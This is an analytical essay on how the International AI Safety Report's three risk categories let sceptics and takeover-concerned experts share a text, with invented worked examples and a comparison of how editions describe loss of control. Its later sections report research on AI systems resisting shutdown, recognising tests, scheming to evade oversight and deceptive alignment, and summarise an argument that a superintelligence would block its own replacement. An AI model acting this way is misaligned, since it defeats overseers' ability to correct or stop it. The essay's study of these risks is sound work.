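# Risk categories as a means of agreement among AI experts: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

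## The report, its three categories and the experts who disagree

The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring scientific assessment of general-purpose AI. It covers what these systems can do, what harm may result and how people can limit it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. In the latest edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Over 100 experts contributed, and their views on some of the largest questions about AI are hard to reconcile.

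The report's contributors disagree about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent researchers to warn that this could happen, as well as Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Gaël Varoquaux of Inria, the French research institute for computing. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's regular co-author, is in the writing group. Hinton and Russell both signed the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A year later they co-authored an article with Bengio in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool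 that people can keep under control without drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. Varoquaux's position is less clear. With Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker, he has criticised the assumption that bigger models are better, but someone could share that criticism whether or not they fear a loss of control.

The report's three categories may have helped these experts agree on a shared text, because people can agree on which category a risk belongs in without agreeing on how likely it is.

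### Origin and editions

Governments asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio says his mandate came from a resolution there by 30 countries and representatives of the European Union (EU) and the United Nations (UN). He says the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, was the inspiration, and that the writers make no policy recommendations, "as requested". Their job was to synthesise published evidence and mark where scientists disagree. An advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies comments on the drafts.

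Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition, appeared in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, with 75 contributing experts. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, followed in January 2025 with 96 experts, shortly before the Paris summit. The current edition came out in February 2026, before the India AI Impact Summit.

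Every edition of the report has the same three headings. Narayanan, Russell and Varoquaux were senior advisers from the interim edition on. Hinton and Kapoor did not join the list until the January 2025 edition, after the headings were set, so it is unlikely that anyone chose the headings with those two in mind. However, Narayanan, who shares Kapoor's views, was an adviser from the start.

The entries under the headings have changed more. The 2024 and 2025 editions each had thirteen, six of them under systemic risks. The 2026 edition has eight in total. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope after what they call extensive consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. The report now covers "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped the entries on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration and the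 global divide in AI research, and added one on risks to human autonomy.

### The three categories of 2026

The categories differ in how the harm comes about. Malicious use is harm that people cause by deliberately using AI. Malfunctions are cases where an AI system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks arise from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. In the glossary, Bengio and colleagues add that these risks come from changes in human behaviour, organisations or social structures, not directly from what a system can do. EU law instead uses "systemic risk" to mean risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might well pose a systemic risk under EU law, but Bengio and colleagues classify that danger as malicious use.

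| Category | Entry in 2026 | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | The use of AI-generated content to change people's beliefs |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | AI that finds software vulnerabilities or writes malicious code for attackers |
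| Malicious use | Biological and chemical risks | AI assistance to people who seek such weapons, novices included |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges | Invented information, flawed code, misleading advice, errors by autonomous agents |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts | Automation of cognitive work and its effect on jobs and wages |
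| Systemic risks | Risks to human autonomy | Weaker critical thinking, excessive trust in AI outputs, reliance on AI companions |

The report qualifies its categories in two ways. It says they "are not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that governments should act on it. Read literally, the second qualification means that a contributor could think loss of control close to impossible and still not object to its inclusion in the chapter. The risks also differ widely in how much they have been observed in practice. Fraud with cloned voices has documented victims, while for some other risks the report had to rely on laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theoretical analysis.

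The report's choice of subject leaves experts a similar freedom to disagree. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, including existing chatbots, image generators and coding agents. The 2026 glossary defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AGI, and some doubt that the idea is worth defining. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI, says in the AI Now Institute's *DeepMind's 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics* that the concept is too vague for rigorous scientific evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that the lack of a definition is beside the point, since even a system that reached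 an agreed threshold would mark no sudden break in what AI is or does. A report on general-purpose AI doesn't have to answer either objection, because the systems it covers already exist.

### What the two groups expect

AGI sceptics doubt that AGI is near or that the idea is a sound basis for judging risk. Experts concerned about AI takeover think there is a serious possibility that advanced AI systems will escape human control, with catastrophic results. In the interim edition, Bengio attributed experts' disagreement over such risks to their different expectations about how fast capabilities will advance, what steps society will take and how well those steps will work.

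Narayanan and Kapoor's sceptical case does not depend on AI progress stalling. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the adoption and slow spread of those products through firms, habits and laws. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign whole plants around it. And while 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. (Those figures are now two years old, but the argument rests on the gap between trying a tool and reorganising work around it.) Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI systems in check without first achieving alignment, that is, making the systems' aims match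 human intentions. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this does not even seem particularly hard. They worry little about self-improving AI, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie mostly outside the systems. They call superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect society to respond with regulation and institutional caution in high-stakes uses, and they want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover.

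Takeover-concerned experts think that sufficiently capable AI would overcome many of those limits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how AI that learns on the job could adapt itself to each organisation and remove the obstacles to its own deployment. In a model of AI take-off by Tom Davidson, who is in the same writing group as Kapoor, even partial automation of intellectual work speeds up adoption. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the starkest version of the position on control. It argues that most goals a superintelligent system might pursue would require abundant energy and computing infrastructure, and that such a system would prevent people from replacing it or changing its goals. Switching one on before anyone has solved alignment would therefore be irreversible, and probably fatal to human civilisation. Not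 everyone who takes a takeover seriously would go so far. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, denies that advanced AI will spread slowly or that control without alignment is enough. It also denies that society can set some risks aside as speculative, or wait until a danger is immediate before preparing for it.

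The experts' views overlap most visibly on malicious use. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues their essay, that AI poses misuse risks. They noted that slow adoption offers no protection against these risks, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its workflows. Their argument here is therefore about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and what governments should do about it. They oppose attempts to keep dangerous AI out of circulation on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, because AI has no bottleneck as hard to get around as the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and rival states can match the leading systems within months. An expert concerned about AI takeover may disagree entirely about the remedy and still describe the threat in much the same way.

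Many experts fit neither group. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the label "AI skeptics", pointing out that they compare AI to electricity. They count as AGI sceptics only because they think AGI is a poor guide to risk. They also regard their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees with them that the effects on jobs will be slow but fears AI's uses in cyberattacks and biology. People whose main concern is bias or privacy have no natural side in the dispute over AGI, and the report has had no entry for their concerns since 2026.

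### The question and its rival answers

The question is whether the division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks made it easier for AGI sceptics and experts concerned about AI takeover to contribute to one text than another arrangement of the same material would have. No known drafting record shows that anyone chose the categories to secure agreement. According to Bengio and colleagues, the declaration that governments issued after the Bletchley summit already named misuse and problems of control as risks of frontier AI, along with wider effects on fairness, privacy and human rights. These are similar to the later headings, so the writers may simply have followed their sponsors' categories.

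According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments behind it. Hinton and Narayanan can therefore both lend their names to it without committing themselves to any of its claims. This is the simplest alternative to the view that the risk categories made agreement possible. Another is that Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text. Advisers can comment during review but cannot veto the text, so a finished report does not prove that they agreed.

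The absence of recommendations may matter more than either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, so a report that proposed such measures would have given them a strong reason to stay away. They prefer to seek common ground in policy. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* looks for policies that people with opposed beliefs can support, whereas the contributors to the report share a description of the risks and leave policy out.

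Finally, the choice of contributors may have left the three categories with less disagreement to bridge. Bengio wrote that his senior advisers held a wide diversity of views, and the list of names supports this. But all of them were willing to take part, and Bengio and colleagues say the contributors share a belief that constructive scientific discourse on AI is necessary. The people least able to accept such a text may not have taken part. Neither Khlaaf nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, is among the named contributors and reviewers. Whether the organisers approached them is not on record.

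These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions. If the disclaimer or the chair's authority was enough to secure agreement, almost any headings would have worked, and the experts' disagreements should have no particular relation to the headings used. If the headings helped, the sharpest disputes should be within single entries, about how likely a harm is or how soon it could occur, and contributors should rarely disagree about where an entry belongs. If agreement depended on the report not recommending policies, equally divided groups of experts should be able to agree on documents with quite different headings, as long as those documents make no recommendations either.

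## Theory: how people with opposed premises can accept one text

People often agree on a position without settling what divides them, and scholars in several fields have tried to explain how. Three accounts bear on the risk categories: a legal theory of how courts reach decisions, a philosophical account of how democracies stay together, and a sociological study of a natural history museum. None concerns risk reports, so using them to make predictions about the categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks extends them beyond their original subjects. They also differ on what the agreement consists of, which affects how much credit the headings could deserve for it.

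### Agreement on particulars

An incompletely theorised agreement is agreement on a conclusion among people who do not agree on the reasons for it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argues that participants in legal disputes try to reach such agreements. They agree on the result of a case and on fairly narrow explanations for it, no more abstract than the case requires, without needing to share a fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. For example, two judges might both rule a dismissal unlawful because the employer skipped a required hearing, although one cares about individual rights and the other about the general welfare.

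Experts on AI could do the same. If they cannot settle whether advanced AI threatens humanity, they can turn to narrower questions, such as whether criminals have used cloned voices or whether a particular model deceived its testers in an experiment. On this account, the experts behind a shared report would agree most firmly on individual findings, and they would make the wording more specific wherever they disagreed. The three headings would contribute little to agreement, because they are among the most abstract parts of the text.

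Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, more readily allows for agreement on headings. He distinguishes agreements on particular doctrines and practices, which sustain the law under an existing constitution, from agreements on abstractions such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, which make it possible to write a constitution. Everyone might likewise accept the heading "malfunctions" and start to argue only when someone has to decide what it covers or how much it matters in a given case.

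The comparison with courts is imperfect because a court has to decide a case, and one party loses. The closest equivalent in the *International AI Safety Report* is the decision to include or omit a risk. Given the report's disclaimer about what inclusion means, an expert who accepts an entry concedes much less than a judge who joins a ruling.

### Agreement that survives a change of power

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) asks how a democracy can hold together when its citizens have irreconcilable religious and moral doctrines. He answers that they can all support the same political conception of justice, each from within their own doctrine. Because different premises can lead to the same conclusions, he compares the shared principles to theorems on which the doctrines converge. In his main example, one group supports toleration and basic liberties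 because its faith leads to them. Another derives them from a general liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. A third supports them without relying on a wider doctrine, because it holds that these political values normally outweigh whatever opposes them.

Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement like a treaty between two hostile states, which each keeps only as long as it benefits. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Any toleration between them was a truce, because either side would have ended it if it became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, people keep supporting the shared principles even if their own side becomes dominant.

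This gives a test for the risk categories. Suppose experts concerned about AI takeover came to heavily outnumber the sceptics among the report's contributors. The arrangement has the stability Rawls describes if they would still list loss of control as one of two entries under malfunctions, but it was a truce if they would immediately give it its own chapter. The same test applies to sceptics, who might delete the entry if they were the large majority. Comparing successive editions offers a partial check, because the evidence and contributors change between them, though the same chair has overseen them all.

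Rawls also advises people to write in a way that asserts as little as possible, in the least controversial form available, and neither affirms nor denies the deeper doctrines that divide them. A report that defines general-purpose AI without reference to human-level ability avoids a dispute in much this way. But agreement on principles is worthless, he argues, unless people also agree on how to assess evidence, and for that he would rely on common sense and on the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial. This condition is harder to meet, because experts on AI risk often disagree about the evidence itself. An experiment in which a model resists being switched off may seem an early warning to one expert and an artefact of an artificial set-up to another. Without a rule for such cases, their agreement that loss of control belongs under malfunctions is of little use.

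Rawls's theory also fits imperfectly because it concerns lasting disagreement. He thinks free societies will always contain opposed doctrines, and that only oppressive state power could impose a single one. The dispute over AI takeover is largely about facts, and events could settle much of it. An arrangement that needs to last ten years doesn't have to meet the standard Rawls designed for ones meant to last generations.

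He also expects that people could develop more than one political conception from the same shared ideas, and he welcomes competition among them. If the same is true of risk categories, the same experts might have accepted any of several quite different divisions, and the three headings would have been sufficient for agreement but not necessary.

### A shared outline with different contents

In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) start from the observation that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". They studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded in 1908. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, wanted specimens and field notes to build theories about how the environment limits the range of species. The amateur collectors enjoyed expeditions and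 wanted to preserve Californian nature, trappers wanted money, and the university wanted funding and prestige. Hardly any of these people needed to care about Grinnell's theories to cooperate with him.

Grinnell's standardised methods are part of the explanation. Collectors used a set format, which amateurs could learn, to record where and when they had caught an animal. The rules covered how to collect but not why, so differences over evolution did not interfere with the work.

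Star and Griesemer's concept of boundary objects provides the rest of the explanation. Boundary objects are things that several groups use, flexible enough to suit each group's needs and robust enough to remain recognisably the same. They are loosely structured in common use and much more tightly structured when a single group uses them. The museum's collection was one type, a repository from which people could take what they needed without discussing their purposes. The concept of a species was another, an idealised description that matched no single specimen exactly. The forms that collectors filled in were a third. The type closest to a risk category is the "coincident boundary", an object whose outline is the same for every group but whose contents differ. Collectors and conservationists drew maps of California with campsites and trails, while professional biologists filled the same outline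 with shaded ecological zones.

"Malfunctions" could be an outline of this sort. A sceptic may fill it mostly with invented citations and faulty code, and an expert worried about AI takeover may fill it mostly with systems that evade human control. On this account, the headings matter a great deal because they give both experts a common point of reference. The account would fail if experts regularly disagreed about which category a case belongs in, because they would then have no shared outline. A rival explanation, based on Grinnell's methods, is that common definitions, citation rules and review procedures may have made it possible to write the report, whatever its chapters were called.

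The museum's maps of campsites and of ecological zones can both be accurate. But a sceptic and an expert concerned about AI takeover who work on the report make incompatible claims about the same future, so at least one of them is badly wrong. A boundary object can help them finish a chapter, but it brings neither closer to the truth. Star and Griesemer say that a joint representation is not consensus and that traces of unfinished conflicts remain in it. They also list harsher ways to produce one, including coercion, silencing and imposing one group's view, so a joint text is weak evidence that a boundary object was used.

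### Sunstein's idea in AI policy

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had already applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy before the report existed, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They address a split between researchers who concentrate on near-term harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who concentrate on long-term ones. This split differs from the one over AI takeover, and Stix and Maas point out that a long-term perspective need not be about AGI. They propose that the two camps set aside a theoretical disagreement when it looks intractable and a shared practical problem urgently needs attention. A disagreement, whether over ethics or uncertain science, counts as intractable if nobody is likely to resolve it soon or if people lack the time to reason it through.

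Stix and Maas base their case for cooperation partly on history. In the early 2000s a public quarrel among nanotechnologists, which peaked in a debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003, left a caricature of the field and, they argue, wasted a chance of political influence. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set common standards for work on recombinant DNA did better, as did the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems and helped create the conditions for the 1972 treaty. Three cases cannot show that unity caused the better outcomes, and Stix and Maas concede that some of the circumstances differed.

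They then describe policies that each camp could support for its own reasons. One example is a norm that researchers should think about misuse before they publish. Some people would support it because they worry about crime, misinformation or the abuse of vulnerable groups, and others because they fear the open development of much more advanced systems. Another example is limits on using AI to shape what citizens see and believe. People concerned with the present would welcome these limits as protection against surveillance and manipulation, and people concerned with the distant future would welcome them as protection against one generation permanently fixing its values in place.

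The *International AI Safety Report* easily meets the first of Stix and Maas's conditions, since nobody expects to resolve the dispute over takeover soon. It meets the second less clearly, because Stix and Maas have in mind an urgent need for policy, and the report's editions only had to be published in time for summits.

Stix and Maas acknowledge several weaknesses in incompletely theorised agreements. Such an agreement may be brittle, because parties who have never examined their underlying disagreement cannot tell which future question will break it. It is a stopgap, and adopting one too early can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. Anyone who proposes one also assumes that AI is an urgent issue and that the debate is intractable, which other people may dispute. The parties may also agree only on broad principles, such as that developers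 should be responsible. Critics of the many published codes of AI ethics complain that these codes give an appearance of agreement and mask tensions over what the principles mean in practice. For Stix and Maas this would be the worst outcome, because people would argue less openly about their differences and still have no usable policy.

Stix and Maas's remedy is to tie every agreement closely to concrete policies. The *International AI Safety Report* cannot do this because it makes no recommendations, so it has to be concrete in other ways, chiefly by presenting specific findings about what AI systems do. But findings alone will not settle one dispute that Stix and Maas identify. Experts who accept every detail of an experiment can still disagree over whether the failures of present systems are small-scale demonstrations of the problems that advanced AI would cause, or whether that is an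 unwarranted extrapolation.

### An example with invented numbers

In an example with invented figures, two imaginary experts each calculate the expected harm from a risk over a fixed period by multiplying its probability by its severity. They agree that a serious episode of malicious use or a serious failure of reliability has a severity of 1, and that a loss of control has a severity of 100.

| Risk | Sceptic A | Concerned expert B |
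|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10% × 1 = 0.10 | 15% × 1 = 0.15 |
| Reliability failures | 20% × 1 = 0.20 | 20% × 1 = 0.20 |
| Loss of control | 0.05% × 100 = 0.05 | 20% × 100 = 20 |
| Malfunctions (reliability failures and loss of control together) | 0.25 | 20.2 |

Both experts can accept the sentence "malfunctions outweigh malicious use". A's estimates are 0.25 for malfunctions and 0.10 for malicious use, and B's are 20.2 and 0.15. But reliability failures make up 80% of A's total for malfunctions, while loss of control makes up 99% of B's. Their estimates for reliability failures are identical and those for malicious use are close. They disagree almost entirely about the probability of loss of control, which B puts 400 times higher than A does, and the agreed sentence doesn't show this.

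If loss of control had its own category, A would rank it last, behind reliability failures and malicious use, while B would rank it first by a wide margin. Neither expert would have changed any estimates, but they could no longer endorse the same ranking of categories.

The original agreement also depends on which other risks are grouped with loss of control. If A put the probability of reliability failures below 5%, A's total for malfunctions would drop below 0.10, and the two would disagree even under the original headings. If an editor instead moved loss of control to malicious use, because somebody has to build and release the system, A would have 0.15 for malicious use and 0.20 for malfunctions, while B would have 20.15 and 0.20, so they would rank the two categories in opposite order. A category can produce agreement only if it combines the disputed risk with an undisputed one that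 the sceptic takes seriously. In the 2026 edition, reliability challenges could serve as the undisputed risk.

The difference matters when someone has to decide how to spend money. If a government halved the probability of reliability failures, A's total for malfunctions would fall by 40% and B's by about 0.5%. If it halved the probability of a loss of control instead, A's total would fall by 10% and B's by almost half.

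The real report, however, does not rank its categories. A list commits A and B to much less than a ranking does, and A could accept a list that includes loss of control, even under its own heading. A would have reason to object to the separate heading only if people take headings as a sign of importance, which they may well do. A chapter on loss of control beside one on malicious use could look like a claim that the two are comparable. Whether it does depends on how people read tables of contents, not on the arithmetic.

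### Which sentences both experts can assert

Whatever the heading, the experts still have to agree on the sentences under it. A and B can accept some kinds of sentence much more easily than others, as four examples about loss of control show. The wording of the examples is simplified, and real reports mix the types.

| Sentence | Sceptic A | Concerned expert B |
|---|---|---|
| "This risk merits assessment" | Can assert it: a small chance of great harm may be worth checking, and the check may show that the fear is exaggerated | Can assert it: this is the largest risk B sees |
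| "Experts disagree about its likelihood" | Can assert it: B disagrees | Can assert it: A disagrees |
| "If capability X arrives, risk Y grows" | Can usually assert it: A may doubt that X will arrive, or expect Y to grow very little | Can assert it: B expects X to arrive and Y to grow a great deal |
| "Y is the most urgent risk" | Cannot assert it | Can assert it |

"This risk merits assessment" is the clearest example of an incompletely theorised agreement, because the experts agree on what to do next without stating their reasons. "Experts disagree about its likelihood", by contrast, describes the experts and makes no claim about AI, so A and B can both assert it with complete confidence while their views remain as far apart as before.

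Conditional sentences are not fully neutral, because they handle disputes about when AI will advance better than disputes about whether people could control it. Suppose that people can lose control of AI only if capability X arrives. B is sure that X will arrive and thinks that a loss of control would then have a 20% chance. A puts the overall risk at 0.05%. If A gives X a 0.25% chance of arriving and loss of control a 20% chance after that, A disagrees with B only about whether X will arrive, and the conditional states their common ground accurately. But A might instead give X a 50% chance of arriving and loss of control only a 0.1% chance after that. This A is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that people can keep capable systems in check. Such a sceptic could agree that the risk "grows", but would mean a rise from zero to 0.1%. If X is superintelligence, a sceptic who finds the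 concept incoherent may be unwilling to assert the conditional at all.

The experts disagree about which single risk is the most urgent. If urgency means only expected harm, both could still say that malfunctions are the most urgent category. But urgency also depends on how soon a harm could occur and whether anyone can do something about it, so in practice they might not agree even on that. Experts who cannot agree about a risk can sometimes agree about the category that contains it. Sunstein observed the reverse in courts, where people who disagree about something abstract look for agreement on something more specific.

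### What a joint text can hide

The wording that allows A and B to share a text may leave its readers worse informed. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) examines a group of scientists who had to decide the maximum acceptable dose of radiation, a technically difficult question of social and political importance. He notes that experts can have many reasons to mask a disagreement and publicly endorse a position as "jointly accepted". The radiation scientists had to choose between reaching a consensus and accurately reporting the nature and degree of their disagreement. Concerns about credibility, authority and expertise shaped how they made that choice.

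The objection is serious in the case of A and B. A minister who hears only that both experts rank malfunctions above malicious use might spend the whole budget on tests of consumer chatbots and believe that both approve. B would think almost all of the money wasted, even though neither expert has told the minister anything false. This is masked disagreement, in which the experts still disagree but a reader cannot see it in their joint text.

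Disagreement is also useful information for readers who cannot judge the science themselves. *What Do Experts Know* considers how it helps laypeople tell expert knowledge from expert opinion. A minister who learns that one specialist puts a probability at 0.05% and another at 20% has good reason to treat both figures as opinion. A minister who reads only the conclusion they share does not see that reason for caution.

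However, a joint text can report its disagreements openly. None of the three accounts requires people to conceal their reasons. Judges who agree on a result can publish separate opinions explaining how each reached it. There is also less pressure to agree when writing a risk report than when setting a dose limit. A limit normally has to be a single figure, whereas a report without recommendations can include a range of estimates, or two opposed arguments, and still serve its purpose.

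Whether this answers Beatty depends on what the text discloses and what its readers have to decide. The sentence "Experts disagree about its likelihood" is true of A and B, whose estimates are 0.05% and 20%, but it would also be true of two people whose estimates were 10% and 15%. Readers learn from it that experts disagree, but not by how much or why. If a reader's decision depends on the size of the gap, a text that says only this still masks what the reader needs to know. The reply succeeds when the text gives the spread of views and explains the reasons for it, for example whether the sceptics doubt that a capability will arrive or believe that people could control it. The text should do this where it discusses the risk and again in any summary, because many officials will read only the summary.

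For some decisions, masking does little harm. Suppose that better reporting of AI failures would cut the probability of both malfunctions by a tenth, and that another measure, at the same cost, would do the same for malicious use. A values the first measure at 0.025 and the second at 0.01. B values them at 2.02 and 0.015. Both prefer the first, so a minister choosing between the measures doesn't need to know their reasons. The reasons matter if the minister must also decide how much to spend on the first measure, because B values it about 80 times as highly as A does.

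Openness also gives A and B something new to argue about, because they have to agree on how to describe their disagreement. The choice between saying that "a few", "some" or "many" experts expect a loss of control can matter a great deal. A may think that even "some" overstates the support for a fringe view, while B may think that it understates the support for a mainstream one.

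## Comparing editions: how the entry on loss of control was placed and worded

The *International AI Safety Report* described experts' disagreement about loss of control in its May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026 editions. All three list loss of control under malfunctions, but each describes the disagreement differently.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
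| Systems of the time | No significant risk, because their capabilities are limited | No meaningful risk, but rudimentary versions of some relevant capabilities | Early signs of relevant capabilities, not at levels that would enable loss of control |
| Likelihood | Implausible, likely, or unlikely but severe enough to consider | Implausible, likely, or of "modest" likelihood and severe enough to warrant attention | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention given the severity |
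| Attribution | "Some experts" and "others", without reasons for each view | "Some" experts for each view | "Some experts" and "others", with the sceptics' main reasons |
| Main evidence | Mathematical models and a few early experiments | Mathematical models and tests of new AI models | Laboratory experiments and tests before release |

Two shorter updates appeared between the last two editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl published the first because AI was changing too quickly for one report a year, as they explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) followed it in November with *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update on technical safeguards and risk management. The changes in wording are easiest to follow in the three full editions.

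### Three opinions in one sentence

In the interim edition, Bengio reports broad agreement that the AI systems known at the time were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control. Experts concerned about AI takeover can accept this without changing their position, since they worry mainly about later, more capable systems. AGI sceptics can accept it too, since they can read it as confirmation that the danger is remote.

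Bengio then turns to future systems and reports that some experts find loss of control implausible, others find it likely, and some consider it a low-likelihood risk that deserves consideration because it would be so severe. All three groups can accept this sentence because it only reports what experts believe and includes each group's opinion. Bengio attributes even the claim that the risk deserves consideration to some of the experts, so someone who thinks the subject is a waste of time can accept the sentence too.

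A policymaker learns from the sentence on loss of control that expert opinion varies widely and that anyone who claims a consensus is wrong. But the policymaker can't tell whether the experts who find loss of control likely are a handful or a third of the field. The sentence also gives no probabilities or time period. An expert who puts the chance at 1% this century might call that "implausible" or "low-likelihood", and only the second term would tell the policymaker that the risk deserves consideration. The experts' reasons are missing too. If most sceptics doubt that the necessary capabilities will arrive, a government could watch for signs of them. If most sceptics instead trust people to control capable systems, it should check that the safeguards they have in mind exist.

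Elsewhere in the entry, Bengio explains some of these gaps. Researchers had no agreed method for estimating how likely loss of control was, or when the relevant capabilities might arrive. With so little research available, they had to rely on expert opinion, although it "cannot replace research". Giving a percentage might well have overstated what anyone knew, but giving a rough count of opinions would not have. Bengio also writes that if the risk is large, dealing with it could require fundamental progress on technical problems in AI safety, a conditional claim that sceptics can usually accept.

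### How the description of expert opinion changed

In January 2025, "low-likelihood" became "modest-likelihood". Bengio's entry gives no reason for the change, which may reflect new evidence, a different set of contributors or an editor's preference. Sceptics could accept "modest" as easily as "low", because either word still described somebody else's opinion. This is a weakness of attributed statements, because their wording can shift towards one side without giving the other much reason to object.

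The definition also changed, so "low" and "modest" do not describe quite the same event. Under the interim definition, loss of control meant that society could not meaningfully constrain some AI agents even if they were clearly causing harm. By 2026, the definition required that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. It would exclude a system that evaded its operators for a weekend before they shut it down at little expense. The stricter definition makes it easier for sceptics to agree that loss of control has not happened, while keeping the outcome that concerned experts fear most among the listed risks.

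Bengio also changed how he used the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In the interim edition he notes that several hundred AI researchers signed it, "though without explicitly referring to loss of control". In January 2025 he writes that loss of control was among their reasons for signing. The one-sentence statement had not changed, and it does not mention control. The later reading is plausible for Hinton and Russell, who have warned of loss of control elsewhere, but others may have signed because they feared engineered pandemics. The 2026 entry does not mention the statement.

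In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reduced the three opinions to two. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others consider it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention given how severe it could be. An expert who puts the probability at 2% and one who puts it at 80% could both belong to the second group. The interim edition distinguished experts who thought loss of control likely from those who thought it a remote possibility worth preparing for.

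The 2026 entry better explains why experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues report that people who find catastrophic outcomes implausible argue either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. They also trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. They cite six works for the view that human extinction is plausible and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible, but these counts don't show how many experts hold each view.

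The 2026 executive summary masks a disagreement about loss of control that the full entry discloses. The interim summary reported that experts disagreed about how plausible loss of control was, when it might occur and how difficult it would be to mitigate. The 2026 summary defines loss of control, notes that current systems lack the capabilities for it but are improving, and adds that models have become better at recognising tests. It omits the dispute, even though it reports one among economists about jobs. Sceptics could fairly complain that officials who read only the summary won't learn that some experts find the scenario implausible, and concerned experts could complain that it doesn't mention that others take human extinction seriously.

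The contributors also describe their disagreements more mildly in the 2026 edition. They say they "differ on some points", whereas in the first two editions they say they continue to disagree on "several questions, minor and major".

### What the laboratory findings changed

In May 2024, much of the evidence was mathematical. Researchers had modelled idealised agents that plan ahead to achieve a goal, and found that many would resist interference, because an agent that is switched off can't achieve any goal. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio illustrates this with an imaginary machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The machine has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own existence, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

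Bengio was cautious about applying these models to real systems. Most assumed that an AI system would acquire a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over what their systems learn. In the interim edition, he judged that the evidence for such behaviour under more realistic conditions was weak. But he also described cases in which AI systems had learned, without being prompted, to create false beliefs in others because this helped them achieve a goal.

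By January 2025, Bengio could draw on tests of newer models. He listed ten capabilities that, in some combination, might allow an AI system to undermine human control. They included situational awareness, a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it, and "scheming", the ability to find ways of achieving goals that involve evading oversight. An evaluation commissioned by OpenAI found that its o1 model had the basic capabilities needed for simple scheming. Bengio called the overall advance "modest". He noted that research on deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its overseers' aims, had mainly used artificial settings.

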